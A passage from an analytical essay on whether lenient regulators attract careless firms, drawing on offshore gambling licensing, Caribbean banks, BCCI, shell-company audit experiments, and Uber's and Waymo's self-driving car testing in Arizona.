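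PokerStars had a licence from the Isle of Man, which required operators to keep players' money separate from their own. Alderney, which licensed Full Tilt, had no equally strict rule. This difference may have mattered more than either regulator's general reputation, although PokerStars was also bigger and more profitable and might have kept the money safe anyway. Full Tilt's players got their money back only because PokerStars bought the company's assets in 2012, in a $731 million settlement with the Department of Justice that included funds for repayments.

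Alderney commissioned a review by Peter Dean, a former chairman of Britain's Gambling Commission. He concluded in 2012 that Alderney had acted properly but should examine licensees' finances more closely. Alderney then tightened its rules on separating players' money and on reporting how much a company owed and held.

Full Tilt is a single case, but it limits how much we can infer from a good reputation. In Shen's model of two markets, a strict licence signals quality only if the regulator is likely to detect a weak company. Alderney carefully checked who its applicants were, but it had no reliable way to tell whether the players' money was still there four years later.

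### Britain starts to require its own licence

British players had lost money at Full Tilt, and Britain's regulator could do nothing about it. Under the Gambling Act 2005, an online operator needed a British licence only if it kept gambling equipment in Britain. Companies could advertise to British customers if they were based in the European Economic Area, Gibraltar or one of the few places on an approved "white list", such as Alderney and the Isle of Man. Curaçao hoped to join the list and began discussing reform of its own law in 2007, according to Altaner. Access to British advertising gave jurisdictions a reason to tighten their rules, but it wasn't enough to make Curaçao do so.

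Most online operators serving Britain were soon based abroad. William Hill and Ladbrokes, two of the country's best-known bookmakers, moved online betting operations to Gibraltar in 2009. Gibraltar licensed selectively, so they had little to gain from looser supervision, but its gambling tax was far lower. In the moving rule from the theory section, they had a large T and a small C, so their move cannot be used to infer how careful they were.

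The Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014 made the need for a British licence depend on where the customer is rather than where the equipment is. An operator now commits an offence if it provides online gambling without a British licence and knows, or should know, that people in Britain are using it. Only licensed operators may advertise. A month after the change, Britain also began taxing online operators, wherever they were based, at 15% of what they won from British customers.

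The Gibraltar Betting and Gaming Association, which represented operators there, challenged the licensing law in the High Court in London. It argued that the law restricted operators' freedom under EU law to provide services and would push players towards unlicensed sites that Britain could not control. It proposed instead that Britain accept the work of trusted regulators such as Gibraltar's, a kind of passport. The government postponed the law from 1 October to 1 November 2014 while the case was pending. Mr Justice Green rejected the challenge on 10 October, accepting that Parliament could legitimately want one regulator to supervise everyone who sold gambling to British consumers. The association then challenged the tax but lost at the European Court of Justice in 2017, because Britain and Gibraltar counted as one member state for this purpose.

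Operators that already served Britain legally could continue while the Gambling Commission considered their applications. The large brands applied and mostly stayed in Gibraltar, because the same British rules and taxes would have applied if they had moved back. Some others left. Pinnacle, a bookmaker known for accepting large bets at a small margin, closed its British accounts. A tax on gross winnings is especially hard on a low-margin business, so Pinnacle's departure isn't evidence that it was careless. The new rules and the tax came so close together that we can't tell how many companies left because of each.

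Because Britain licenses gambling companies by where their customers are, it could punish companies based elsewhere. In 2023 the William Hill group settled with the Gambling Commission for £19.2 million, including £12.5 million from the Gibraltar company that ran its main website. One new customer had spent £23,000 in 20 minutes without any checks. The failure resembles those in the Curaçao settlement, but the sum was nearly 2,000 times the fine per casino there. The case also shows that established firms under strict rules can be careless.

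In Britain's version of the sub-licence, a licensed company may run a "white label" site under the brand of another firm, which needs no licence of its own. TGP Europe, based on the Isle of Man, did this for several Asian-facing betting brands that sponsored English football clubs. In 2025 the Gambling Commission found that TGP had failed to check its partners properly. Faced with a £3.3 million penalty and orders to improve, TGP gave up its licence. Renting out its licence gave TGP, like Curaçao's master licensees, a reason not to check its partners closely, but in Britain a regulator could hold the licence holder responsible for them.

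As more countries require their own licence, a lenient offshore licence becomes less useful to careful firms, which will hold licences wherever their players are. The firms that still depend on Curaçao or Anjouan will increasingly be those that can't or won't get a local licence. The selection effect there may therefore grow even if neither jurisdiction changes anything.

### Players who leave for unlicensed sites

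The argument Gibraltar's operators made in court is now the gambling industry's main objection to strict rules. Identity checks, spending limits and high taxes make licensed gambling less attractive, while an unlicensed casino can offer bigger bonuses and run fewer checks. Players who switch to unlicensed casinos lose all the protection the rules were meant to give them.

The Betting and Gaming Council, the licensed operators' trade body, paid for the studies behind the best-known British estimates. The consultancy PwC estimated in 2021 that the unlicensed share of online stakes had grown from 1.2% to 2.3% in about two years, and that unlicensed online stakes had reached £2.8 billion. The Gambling Commission's chief executive at the time wrote that the regulator's own evidence suggested the industry might be exaggerating the threat. A 2024 study by Frontier Economics put illegal stakes at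 up to £4.3 billion a year, including £2.7 billion online. The online figure is slightly lower than PwC's, although the methods differ. Stakes also make the market look larger than revenue does, because gamblers bet the same money several times.

The Dutch figures support the objection much better. Only about half of the money that Dutch online gamblers lost in 2024 went to licensed companies, according to Chambers' *Gaming Law 2025* (2025), and the consultancy H2 Gambling Capital expects the share to fall to 47% in 2026. The Netherlands has tightened deposit limits and raised gambling taxes. But it has licensed online casinos only since October 2021, so many players already had accounts with unlicensed ones. Most British players in 2014, by contrast, were using companies that then got a British licence. The Dutch regulator has also found that more than nine in ten players use only licensed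 sites. Combined with the share of losses, this implies that a small group of heavy gamblers accounts for most of the illegal market.

In Britain a gambler can use a service called GamStop to exclude themselves from all licensed sites, but some websites advertise casinos that are "not on GamStop". The people who use these casinos may be the ones the rules were supposed to protect, so unlicensed sites can do a lot of harm even with a small market share. Tupikova (2026), in *The Guardian Takes the Casino Secrets Leak to Britain*, reports that the Guardian has used the leaked Curaçao files to investigate who serves British players without a licence, and has named Santeda, BC.Game and Stake.

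The British evidence indicates that requiring a local licence did not drive most customers away. The Dutch experience suggests that a country can lose far more of the market if it makes licensed gambling much less attractive, and that enforcement against foreign sites does not offset the loss. A clearer test began in April 2026, when Britain raised its tax on online casino winnings from 21% to 40%. If many players then leave for unlicensed sites with better odds, that will show that they care about price, without showing whether they mind the safety checks.

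## Offshore banks and shell companies

Small Caribbean islands were selling bank licences to foreigners before Curaçao issued its first offshore gambling licences in 1996. Some of the licensed banks turned out to be frauds, which helped give tax havens their reputation for attracting crooks. But when researchers posed as dubious customers and asked firms around the world to set up anonymous companies, firms in tax havens were the most likely to insist on seeing a passport.

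### Montserrat's 300 banks

In the late 1980s, Montserrat, a British territory in the Caribbean, had about 12,000 people and some 300 offshore banks. OffshoreAlert's *Latest on massive Grenada banking fraud* describes them as "paper" banks with phantom capital that defrauded foreign clients of tens of millions of dollars.

Elected local ministers controlled the licences, although Britain was ultimately responsible for the territory. In February 1989 the British government told Parliament that it had hired the accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to review offshore finance in Montserrat and four other Caribbean territories (UK Parliament, *Caribbean Territories*). British police were soon investigating the banks too.

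That December Britain took control of offshore finance from Montserrat's ministers and gave it to local officials who answered to the Governor, London's representative on the island. The review came out a month later, and Anguilla's government agreed to a similar transfer, according to *Economic Issues*, a Foreign Office record. The authorities closed the 300 banks in 1989 and 1990. The transfer may have helped, because an official under the Governor has less to gain from licence fees than a minister who has to fund a budget and win elections.

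Montserrat's offer clearly attracted many banks that were banks in name only, but we can't tell what share of them were dishonest. Losing a licence doesn't prove fraud, because many of the banks may never have opened, like many of Estonia's crypto firms. The reported losses are also modest. Even $90 million would average only $300,000 per bank, so either most of the banks stole little or a few did most of the stealing.

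### Stanford's move to Antigua

More is known about Guardian International Bank, one of the 300, because its owner, the Texan businessman Allen Stanford, later stood trial. He founded the bank in 1985. A former FBI agent told The Independent that American investigators suspected it of laundering money for Colombian drug cartels and posted people outside to watch it. Stanford then surrendered his licence and left the island before the investigation went further. According to OffshoreAlert's *Guardian International Bank*, he gave up the licence to stop the authorities from revoking it.

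He moved the bank to neighbouring Antigua and later renamed it Stanford International Bank. It sold certificates of deposit (savings left with a bank for a fixed period) that paid more interest than American banks did. When American authorities shut the business down in February 2009, it owed its customers about $7 billion. Many of the investments it had reported did not exist, and Stanford had secretly borrowed well over $1 billion of the customers' money. A Texas jury convicted him of fraud in 2012, and the judge sentenced him to 110 years in prison.

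James Davis, Stanford's finance chief, admitted in his plea agreement that since 1988, when the bank was still in Montserrat, he had been falsifying the accounts it sent to regulators. As with FTX, the misconduct began before the move. Stanford's reason for moving is clearer than FTX's, because he left while investigators were watching his bank. He also had little to gain in tax, since Montserrat was a tax haven too. In the moving rule from the theory section, T was close to zero and C was large.

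Stanford then helped make Antigua more lenient. He became one of the island's largest employers and lent money to its government. OffshoreAlert heard that he had paid for a report the government received during a review of its offshore sector. In April 1999 the US Treasury warned American banks about transactions involving Antigua, because the country had weakened its money-laundering law and put representatives of offshore firms on the board of their own regulator. Leroy King, who later ran Antigua's financial regulator, took bribes from Stanford and went to prison in the United States.

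A large firm on a small island may be able to change the rules after it arrives, making a lenient jurisdiction more lenient. The simple split between selection and treatment assumes that the rules stay the same.

### A bank that nobody supervised as a whole

The Pakistani banker Agha Hasan Abedi founded the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) in 1972. Stanford dealt with one regulator at a time, but BCCI had many. Its holding company was in Luxembourg and owned two main banks, one licensed in Luxembourg and the other in the Cayman Islands. Managers ran the group from London, and it did business in about 70 countries.

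Each regulator could see only part of BCCI. Luxembourg's regulator had no power over the holding company, and nearly all of the group's business was in other countries. The Bank of England treated Luxembourg as the main supervisor, though BCCI's managers were in London. The group's two banks had different auditors until 1987.

Suppose the Luxembourg bank has lent $100 million to a shipping company that can't repay. Just before its financial year ends, the bank sells the loan to the Cayman bank for $100 million. The Luxembourg bank's accounts now look healthy, and the Cayman regulator sees only that the Cayman bank has bought a loan. To discover the loss, someone would have to compare both banks' books and check whether the borrower was still paying.

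BCCI pleaded guilty to laundering drug money in Florida in January 1990 but stayed open for another 18 months. In June 1991, its auditors told the Bank of England about fraud on a huge scale. On 5 July, regulators in several countries closed the group, which was missing billions of dollars.

BCCI split itself between two jurisdictions and so got weaker supervision than either would have given a bank that did all its business there. It did not need an especially lenient regulator, and a comparison of the two countries' rules would not have revealed this weakness.

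### The 1992 Basel standards

The Basel Committee, where bank regulators from the leading economies agree on common standards, already had guidelines for supervising international banks. After BCCI collapsed, the committee turned some of them into four requirements, set out in *Minimum Standards for the Supervision of International Banking Groups* (1992). The standards require a home authority to supervise each international banking group as a whole, and to obtain and check financial information about the group's worldwide business. The authority must also be able to stop the group from adopting a structure that obstructs supervision or from opening in particular countries.

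A bank that wants to open abroad needs permission from the authorities in both its home country and the host country. Before they give it, the two authorities must agree that each may collect information from the other's territory, if necessary by inspecting the bank there. If the host finds that any of these conditions is not met, it can restrict the bank or refuse it entry. It may also admit a bank with a weak home supervisor, but must then supervise the local business itself.

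BCCI's structure would have failed the first requirement. The standards also give banks a reason to avoid lenient regulators, because a bank licensed by a regulator that other countries don't trust may no longer be able to open branches in those countries. In the moving rule, this raises R for banks that want to expand but not for paper banks that never wanted a branch, so lenient places could end up with an even worse selection of banks.

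The committee had no power to enforce the standards, which included a generous exception for home authorities that were still "actively working" towards them. A law journal article, *Basle Committee minimum standards* (1992), argued that the standards did not significantly improve regulation and left gaps that banks could use. The Basle Committee (1996) and a group of offshore regulators later published 29 recommendations for solving problems supervisors had met in applying the standards.

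The United States had already written a similar condition into law. Under a 1991 act, the Federal Reserve normally lets a foreign bank open a branch only if the bank's home authority supervises it comprehensively. GAO's *International Banking*, a review by the audit office of the US Congress, considered whether other countries could use this law as a model.

Stanford's bank still grew for another 17 years after the standards appeared. The standards and the American law apply when a bank opens an establishment in another country. Stanford International Bank took money from Americans largely through a brokerage that Stanford owned in Houston, so it didn't need an American branch. Host countries had a right to refuse foreign banks, but a bank could avoid being refused by selling across the border. Britain licenses gambling firms based on where their customers are, and a similar rule for banks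 would have covered such sales.

### Shopping for an untraceable company

In an experiment on shell companies, researchers contacted thousands of ordinary businesses, so its evidence doesn't depend on famous scandals like these. A shell company has no staff or real business. Most have legitimate uses, such as holding property, but a criminal can hide behind one if nobody knows who owns it. The FATF's money-laundering standards therefore require governments to ensure that authorities can find a company's real owner. At the time of the experiment, hardly any official company registers recorded the real owner, so identifying owners was up to company-service firms.

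The political scientist Jason Sharman first tried the idea in 2009 with 54 such firms. He recalls in Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* (2016) that anonymous companies were much easier to set up in the United States and other rich countries than in tax havens. One firm in Wyoming suggested he also pay to use an employee's Social Security number to obscure the trail.

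For the full experiment in *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted a company in order to pay less tax, limit their liability and keep their affairs confidential. Each consultant asked what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

Findley and colleagues randomly chose which version of the email each firm received, so that any difference in the replies would come from the wording, not the firm. In the basic version, the customer came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden. In a second, the customer came from a country known for corruption, such as Uzbekistan, and worked on government purchasing. In a third, the customer was a citizen of a country such as Lebanon or Yemen who lived in Saudi Arabia and advised Muslim charities, a profile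 meant to suggest a risk of terrorist financing. Other versions mentioned the FATF's rules, warned of penalties or offered extra money for confidentiality.

A firm complied fully if it demanded a certified copy of a photo identity document, partially if it accepted weaker proof, and not at all if it was willing to set up the company without any identification. The researchers also calculated a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer would have to contact to get an offer that required no identification. If 5% of emails produce such an offer, the count is 20.

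In *Anonymous shell companies*, Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017) later analysed 2,280 emails from the basic version and three versions about the rules. The table's counts and American figures come from the original report, and its other percentages come from this later analysis. The two used different sets of emails, so the columns don't match exactly.

| Location of firms | Firms contacted per untraceable offer | Asked for no identification | Complied fully | Did not reply |
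|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax havens | 25.2 | 4.8% | 36.5% | 33.5% |
| Rich countries (OECD members) | 7.8 | 13.1% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Developing countries | 12 | 7.9% | 9.6% | 55.5% |
| United States (separate sample) | 10.9 | 9.2% | under 1% | 77.3% |

Anonymous companies were about three times as hard to obtain in tax havens as in rich countries. Firms in the Cayman Islands, Jersey, the Seychelles and the Bahamas never offered one. The Bahamas later licensed FTX.

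The American count looks better than that of other rich countries only because most American firms ignored the emails. Of those that replied, 41.5% asked for no identification, compared with 16.5% in the international sample. Wyoming, Delaware and Nevada were among the worst states, and firms there were the most likely to sell to foreigners. American firms that specialised in setting up companies were more willing to sell an untraceable one than firms from any other country in the ranking except Kenya.

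Silence could be a polite way of rejecting a suspicious customer, in which case the results would be too pessimistic. To test this, the researchers sent a harmless message to the firms that had not replied, asking whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored this message too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk.

### How firms treated risky customers

Firms are supposed to check risky customers more carefully, but a hint of corruption made almost no difference. In the international sample, 8.7% of the basic emails and 8.9% of those suggesting corruption led to an offer without identification. Firms were even less likely to demand certified documents from the apparently corrupt customers. Emails suggesting terrorism led to fewer such offers (5.4%), although one firm told this customer that it could arrange anonymity for "an extra $25".

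Telling firms about the FATF's rules had little effect overall. But when the email to American firms mentioned that the IRS enforced disclosure, the share asking for no identification fell from 11.1% to 7.6%.

Findley and colleagues also concluded that money could persuade firms to break the rules, but their results are mixed. When the customer offered to pay extra, the share of firms that demanded certified documents fell from 18.9% to 14.2%. The share that asked for no documents also fell, from 8.7% to 6%, though that drop may have been chance. If the extra money had led firms to drop their checks, we would expect that share to rise.

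### Why the tax havens did better

Allred and colleagues attribute the havens' record to their vulnerability. A small haven may depend on selling companies to foreigners, and it has little power to resist if the FATF blacklists it. A large rich country can neglect the same rules with much less risk.

Firms' reactions to the emails fit this explanation. In tax havens, outright refusals rose from 5.7% to 14.5% when the customer mentioned the FATF's rules and appealed to the firm's sense of what was proper. More haven firms didn't reply when the customer warned about penalties. In rich countries, none of the three messages about the rules had a statistically significant effect.

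The havens' bad reputation may have been accurate when they acquired it. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, compared the experiment with a database of the written rules on financial secrecy and money laundering in 61 jurisdictions. In 2000, most havens had weaker rules than the large economies. By 2015, after years of foreign pressure, many had stricter ones.

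Places with stricter written rules in 2010 generally had better results in the experiment, but the rules accounted for only about 17% of the variation. Enforcement probably explains some of the rest. According to the original report, several countries that regulated company-service firms had near-perfect records, while many others, including the United States, did not regulate them at all. Regulation may have made these firms more careful, or it may have driven the careless ones out of business. The experiment can't separate these effects because it didn't follow firms over time.

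Findley and colleagues also argued that rich countries could easily afford to do better, since poorer ones had already done so. This argument is less convincing. Firms in developing countries made fewer anonymous offers partly because they replied less often, and they were even less likely than firms in rich countries to demand certified documents.

### What the experiment does not measure

The researchers tested the firms that sell companies, not the people who buy them. A firm in the British Virgin Islands can keep a certified passport copy for every client and still have many clients who evade tax. In 2016 the Panama Papers, a leak from the Panamanian law firm Mossack Fonseca, exposed more than 200,000 offshore companies, over half of them registered in the British Virgin Islands. Their owners included politicians who wanted to hide their wealth. Such customers may not mind showing a passport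 if they trust the firm to keep it secret.

The experiment also doesn't show which places criminals choose. The report lists cases from both the United States and tax havens. The arms dealer Viktor Bout used companies in Texas, Delaware and Florida, while corrupt Russian tax officials used companies in Cyprus and the British Virgin Islands. A criminal may prefer a haven for its low taxes or its banks, even if an anonymous company is easier to buy in Delaware.

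Some other limits matter less. The researchers stopped after receiving an offer and didn't buy the companies, but Sharman had earlier followed 45 firms to the final step, and none changed its requirements. The researchers found most of the firms through internet searches. Allred and colleagues suspect that firms that are harder to find break the rules more often, so violations may be more common than the results show.

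The experiment helps answer which firms a lenient jurisdiction attracts mainly by showing which jurisdictions are lenient. A study that counted every tax haven as lenient would have misclassified Jersey. If Delaware was the more lenient place to buy a company, finding many dubious companies there would support the idea that leniency attracts careless customers, while finding many in Jersey would need another explanation.

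### The second round

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Offers without identification rose from 8.7% to 10%, and full compliance fell from 9.7% to 5.6%. Refusals, which also leave the customer without an anonymous company, rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. Full compliance and refusals together made up about 20% of outcomes in both rounds.

Findley and colleagues warned against reading much into the small changes, because the two lists of firms differed. Some firms, including Mossack Fonseca, had closed in the meantime. Still, ten years of new rules had produced no visible improvement. The published comparison is global, so it doesn't show whether the havens kept their lead.

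An anonymous company is much more useful with a bank account. In *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) therefore set up real shell companies and asked all of the world's internationally connected banks to open accounts for them. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes 12 companies, some from places that banks should associate with tax evasion, corruption or terrorism, including the British Virgin Islands, Papua New Guinea and Pakistan. The banks, like the company-service firms, paid very little attention to these differences. This weakens the argument that a suspicious home jurisdiction puts a company at much of a disadvantage.

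### Ownership registers in 2025 and 2026

While the researchers were testing company-service firms, some governments were making companies report their real owners to an official register. Britain opened a public one in 2016. At first nobody checked the entries, and one company listed its owner as Jesus Christ, a resident of "Heaven". Since November 2025 Britain has been phasing in compulsory identity checks for owners and directors.

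EU countries also created registers of company owners, but in 2022 the EU's highest court struck down the rule that opened them to everyone, because the rule violated the owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. Member states had until July 2026 to implement it.

The United States passed its own reporting law, the Corporate Transparency Act, in 2021. From January 2024, companies had to start reporting their owners' details to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury. Unlike the British register, the American one required an image of each owner's identity document, but it was closed to the public. This requirement would have helped close the gap found in the experiment, because FinCEN would have collected identification even if the company-service firm didn't.

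The US government abandoned most of its beneficial ownership reporting requirements in March 2025, when an interim rule exempted American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. On 11 August 2026 FinCEN made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already submitted. The exemption now covers 99.9% of companies, according to Randall's *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (2026), and financial advisers have less information for checking their clients.

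Foreign companies that register to do business in an American state must still report their foreign owners. But a foreigner who wants to avoid this can form a company in Delaware or Wyoming instead, because all companies created in the United States are exempt, whoever owns them. The rule therefore gives people who want to hide their ownership a reason to choose an American company over a foreign one.

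Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act*, a law firm's commentary, cautions that the law could apply to American companies again. Congress has not repealed it, so a later administration could write a new rule and resume collecting the information.

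## Self-driving car testing in Arizona

Arizona offered light regulation to companies testing self-driving cars. The testing put the state's own residents at risk, rather than customers abroad. The ride-hailing firm Uber accepted the offer soon after refusing to apply for a permit in California, and fifteen months later one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, accepted the same offer and later published a very good safety record.

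### Arizona opens its roads

Doug Ducey became Arizona's governor in January 2015. Within weeks he fired a regulator who had planned a sting against Uber and Lyft drivers who were operating illegally, according to *How Arizona became a driverless car utopia* (2017), a New York Times article. That August he signed an executive order that allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads as long as someone, inside or outside the car, could direct it if necessary. He also created an oversight committee, which met twice in two years according to the newspaper and once according to 12 News, a Phoenix television station.

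Google came to Arizona before Uber did. Reuters' *Google Is Expanding Self-Driving Car Testing to This City* (April 2016) reported that four Google cars were mapping the Phoenix area, the company's fourth American test site. Google said it wanted to test its sensors in extreme heat and dust, and that Arizona welcomed research. It had also been arguing with California since December 2015 over draft rules that would require a steering wheel, pedals and a licensed driver in every test car. Governor Ducey had lobbied the chairman of Google's parent company in person.

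The desert was probably a real reason for Google to test in Arizona, not just a pretext. Waymo's *Getting to know our neighbors in the Valley of the Sun* (2016) describes dust storms, which its cars had never encountered in California, and trucks that drive at 3 mph on 45 mph roads while watering roadside plants. But Google also had another reason to come, and its arrival doesn't show how much each one mattered.

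Uber was also in Arizona before its dispute with California. CBS News' *Emails reveal Uber's cozy relationship with Arizona governor* reports that the company began testing on public roads there in August 2016. In an email that month, an Uber executive asked the governor's staff to recommend "someone discreet" in the Phoenix police the company could inform.

### Uber's week in San Francisco

In mid-December 2016, Uber launched a self-driving pilot in San Francisco without the state's testing permit. The permit cost $150, according to IBTimes UK's *Uber reverses course, says it will apply for California permit*, and 20 other companies had one. Uber argued that its cars didn't meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle because a person had to monitor them.

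Within days, a video showed one of the cars running a red light. Uber blamed the human operator, but the self-driving system later turned out to be at fault (Morris, 2018, *At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash*).

On 21 December California's Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 test cars. It also promised to process any application from Uber quickly, according to KQED's *Uber Pulls Self-Driving Cars From S.F. Streets, Sends Them to Arizona*. Uber said it did not plan to apply. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had already begun inviting the company on Twitter, and the cars left for Arizona by truck on 22 December. "California may not want you, but we do," he said in a statement (Galvan, 2016, *Uber moves self-driving cars from California to Arizona*).

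### What the two states required

Arizona's transport department advertised the difference from California, whose rules had been in place since 2014. Its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) described the state as ideal for such tests partly because it required no special permits or licences.

| Requirement at the end of 2016 | California | Arizona |
|---|---|---|
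| Permission to test | Permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles | Ordinary vehicle registration |
| Preparation | Earlier tests in controlled conditions and special training for operators | None specified |
| Crashes | A detailed report on every crash, however minor | No special report |
| Disengagements | A yearly report, which the state published | No report |
| Insurance | $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee | Ordinary liability insurance |

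A disengagement happens when the self-driving system switches off or the human operator takes over. In California tests in 2017, Waymo's cars averaged about 5,600 miles between disengagements. In March 2018 Uber was struggling to reach a target of 13 miles in Arizona, and a year earlier its operators had been taking over about once a mile, according to BuzzFeed News' *Internal Metrics Show How Often Uber's Self-Driving Cars Need Human Help*.

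The $150 permit fee was negligible for a company of Uber's size. The greater burden of California's rules may have been the publicity, since the state would have published Uber's figures alongside Waymo's. If so, the saving from leaving (C in the theory section's moving rule) would be larger for the company with the worse cars. However, Uber never gave publicity as a reason for leaving.

These figures are also a poor measure of care. The companies drove on different roads and may have counted takeovers differently. A company with an unreliable system can still be careful if it puts enough trained people in the car to catch the system's mistakes.

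### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, a suburb of Phoenix, away from any crosswalk. An Uber test car was approaching at about 45 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the collision in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

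The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again and later a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements. It therefore predicted she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, although she was walking steadily into the car's path.

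The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in an emergency, so that false alarms wouldn't cause violent braking. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not prevent it, so the car sounded an alert, began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking system. Uber switched that system off in self-driving mode because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed the interference by changing the frequency of its own radars, and it kept Volvo's system on.

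The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up one second before impact. The NTSB concluded that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor safety practices, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs as contributing factors. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

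Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. Despite some employees' safety concerns, it then cut this to one, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed every operator, but managers seldom checked the recordings, even though they had caught 18 people breaking the phone policy in less than a year. Uber had no safety division. It knew that pedestrians jaywalk, because it trained its operators to watch for this.

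### Did Arizona attract a careless company or create one?

Uber refused to get California's permit, and its cars ran red lights there before it moved them to Arizona, which required almost nothing of companies testing self-driving cars. Of the companies testing in California, only Uber was in open conflict with the regulator. This suggests that Arizona attracted a company that was already less careful.

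But the move was less of an escape than it looked. Uber already had a testing programme in Arizona, and it wouldn't say whether it had planned to send more cars there anyway (Kokalitcheva, 2016, *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*). An internal document quoted in Dailymotion's *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Were Struggling Before Arizona Crash* listed "favorable regulatory environment, favorable weather conditions" as the reasons for choosing Phoenix.

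In March 2017 Uber obtained the California permit it had refused. KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?* reports that the permit covered two cars and that Uber was the 26th company to hold one. So Uber could accept California's rules, at least for a small fleet, while it did most of its testing elsewhere.

Uber decided to use a single operator about nine months after the move, so the decision could be a treatment effect. It isn't clear that stricter rules would have prevented it. California required a trained operator to monitor the car but did not require a second one. The NTSB describes the change as a general operational decision by Uber, which held a California permit at the time. But if the whole fleet had stayed in California, the state would have published how often operators had to take over, and someone might have objected to leaving one person alone with such an unreliable system.

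There is therefore some evidence that Uber was careless before it moved, but it is weaker than the evidence about FTX, which was already misusing customers' money. Uber's move shows that a company could break one state's testing rules, lose its cars' registrations, and be sending the cars to another state a day later. One firm cannot show how often this happens or whether careless companies were more likely than careful ones to accept Arizona's offer, and Uber's move was studied so closely only because Herzberg died.

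### The companies that came without a scandal

General Motors, Ford, Intel and Lyft also tested in Arizona. *Arizona Streets Open To Self-Driving Cars* (Coppola, Beene and Hull, 2018) reports that by March 2018 the state had more than 600 self-driving test cars, against about 365 in California. In its document, Uber put its fleet around Phoenix at more than 150 cars, while the NTSB counted 40 at Uber's Tempe centre. Uber also tested in nearby Scottsdale, which may explain the difference between the two counts. Depending on which count is used, Uber had between 7% and 25% of the state's test cars.

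If the other companies were careful, Arizona did not attract mainly careless ones. Attracting mainly careless companies would have required them to be far more likely to come than careful ones. However, no investigator examined the other companies as thoroughly as the NTSB examined Uber, and a company without a fatal crash may have been lucky.

Google, Ford, General Motors and Uber also had California permits, so they could decide which tests to run in each state. Waymo nearly halved its test miles in California in 2017. That autumn it began running cars with nobody in the driver's seat in Chandler, another Phoenix suburb, months before California had rules that allowed this. A lenient jurisdiction can thus attract a careful firm's most adventurous tests, which wouldn't show up in a comparison of which firms came.

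Waymo has published far more about its safety than Uber did. It reported 18 collisions, none of which caused severe injuries, in 6.1 million miles around Phoenix from January 2019 through September 2020. A later study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix and three other cities, up to January 2025, found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have on similar roads. Waymo's researchers wrote both studies, but the crashes in the later one also appear in reports that companies have had to file with the federal government since 2021.

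A direct comparison with Uber isn't possible, because the NTSB does not give the total distance driven and one death is too few to calculate a reliable rate. Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode in the 18 months before Herzberg's death, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Waymo's later figures also come from a much more mature system than the one it brought to Arizona in 2016. They show that the offer attracted a company that became very safe, but they are weaker evidence of how careful it was when it arrived.

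### Arizona after the crash

Seventeen days before Herzberg died, Ducey signed a new order on cars with nobody inside. A company had to state in writing that such cars met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop safely if the system failed, and were properly registered and insured. The transport department had no process for checking these statements. A company with an operator in the car, as Uber had, didn't need to submit anything.

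Eight days after the crash, Ducey suspended Uber's tests, calling the crash "an unquestionable failure" to put public safety first (Korosec, 2018, *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor*). Uber had already stopped testing everywhere, and it closed its Tempe operation in May. In October, Ducey set up a research institute for self-driving technology. A brick path near the crash site had looked like a walkway, and the city of Tempe replaced it with rocks.

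None of this changed the rules for other companies. In November 2019 the NTSB noted that they could still test in Arizona as Uber had. It recommended that the state require a safety plan from each company and have experts review it before allowing tests. Pennsylvania, where Uber had also tested before the crash, had already introduced a voluntary permit with a similar review. Uber obtained one and resumed testing there in December 2018, with two operators per car and a top speed of 25 mph. That was more cautious than Pennsylvania required, so the crash probably changed Uber's behaviour at least as much as the new rules did.

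In 2021 Arizona's legislature wrote the main terms of Ducey's order into law. Companies still vouch for their own driverless cars under that law. Waymo had opened its driverless taxi service around Phoenix to the public in October 2020 and had about 500 cars there by late 2025. By then it had roughly twice as many in the San Francisco Bay Area, so California's stricter rules did not keep it away for long. Tesla received permission to run a ride-hailing service in Arizona in November 2025.

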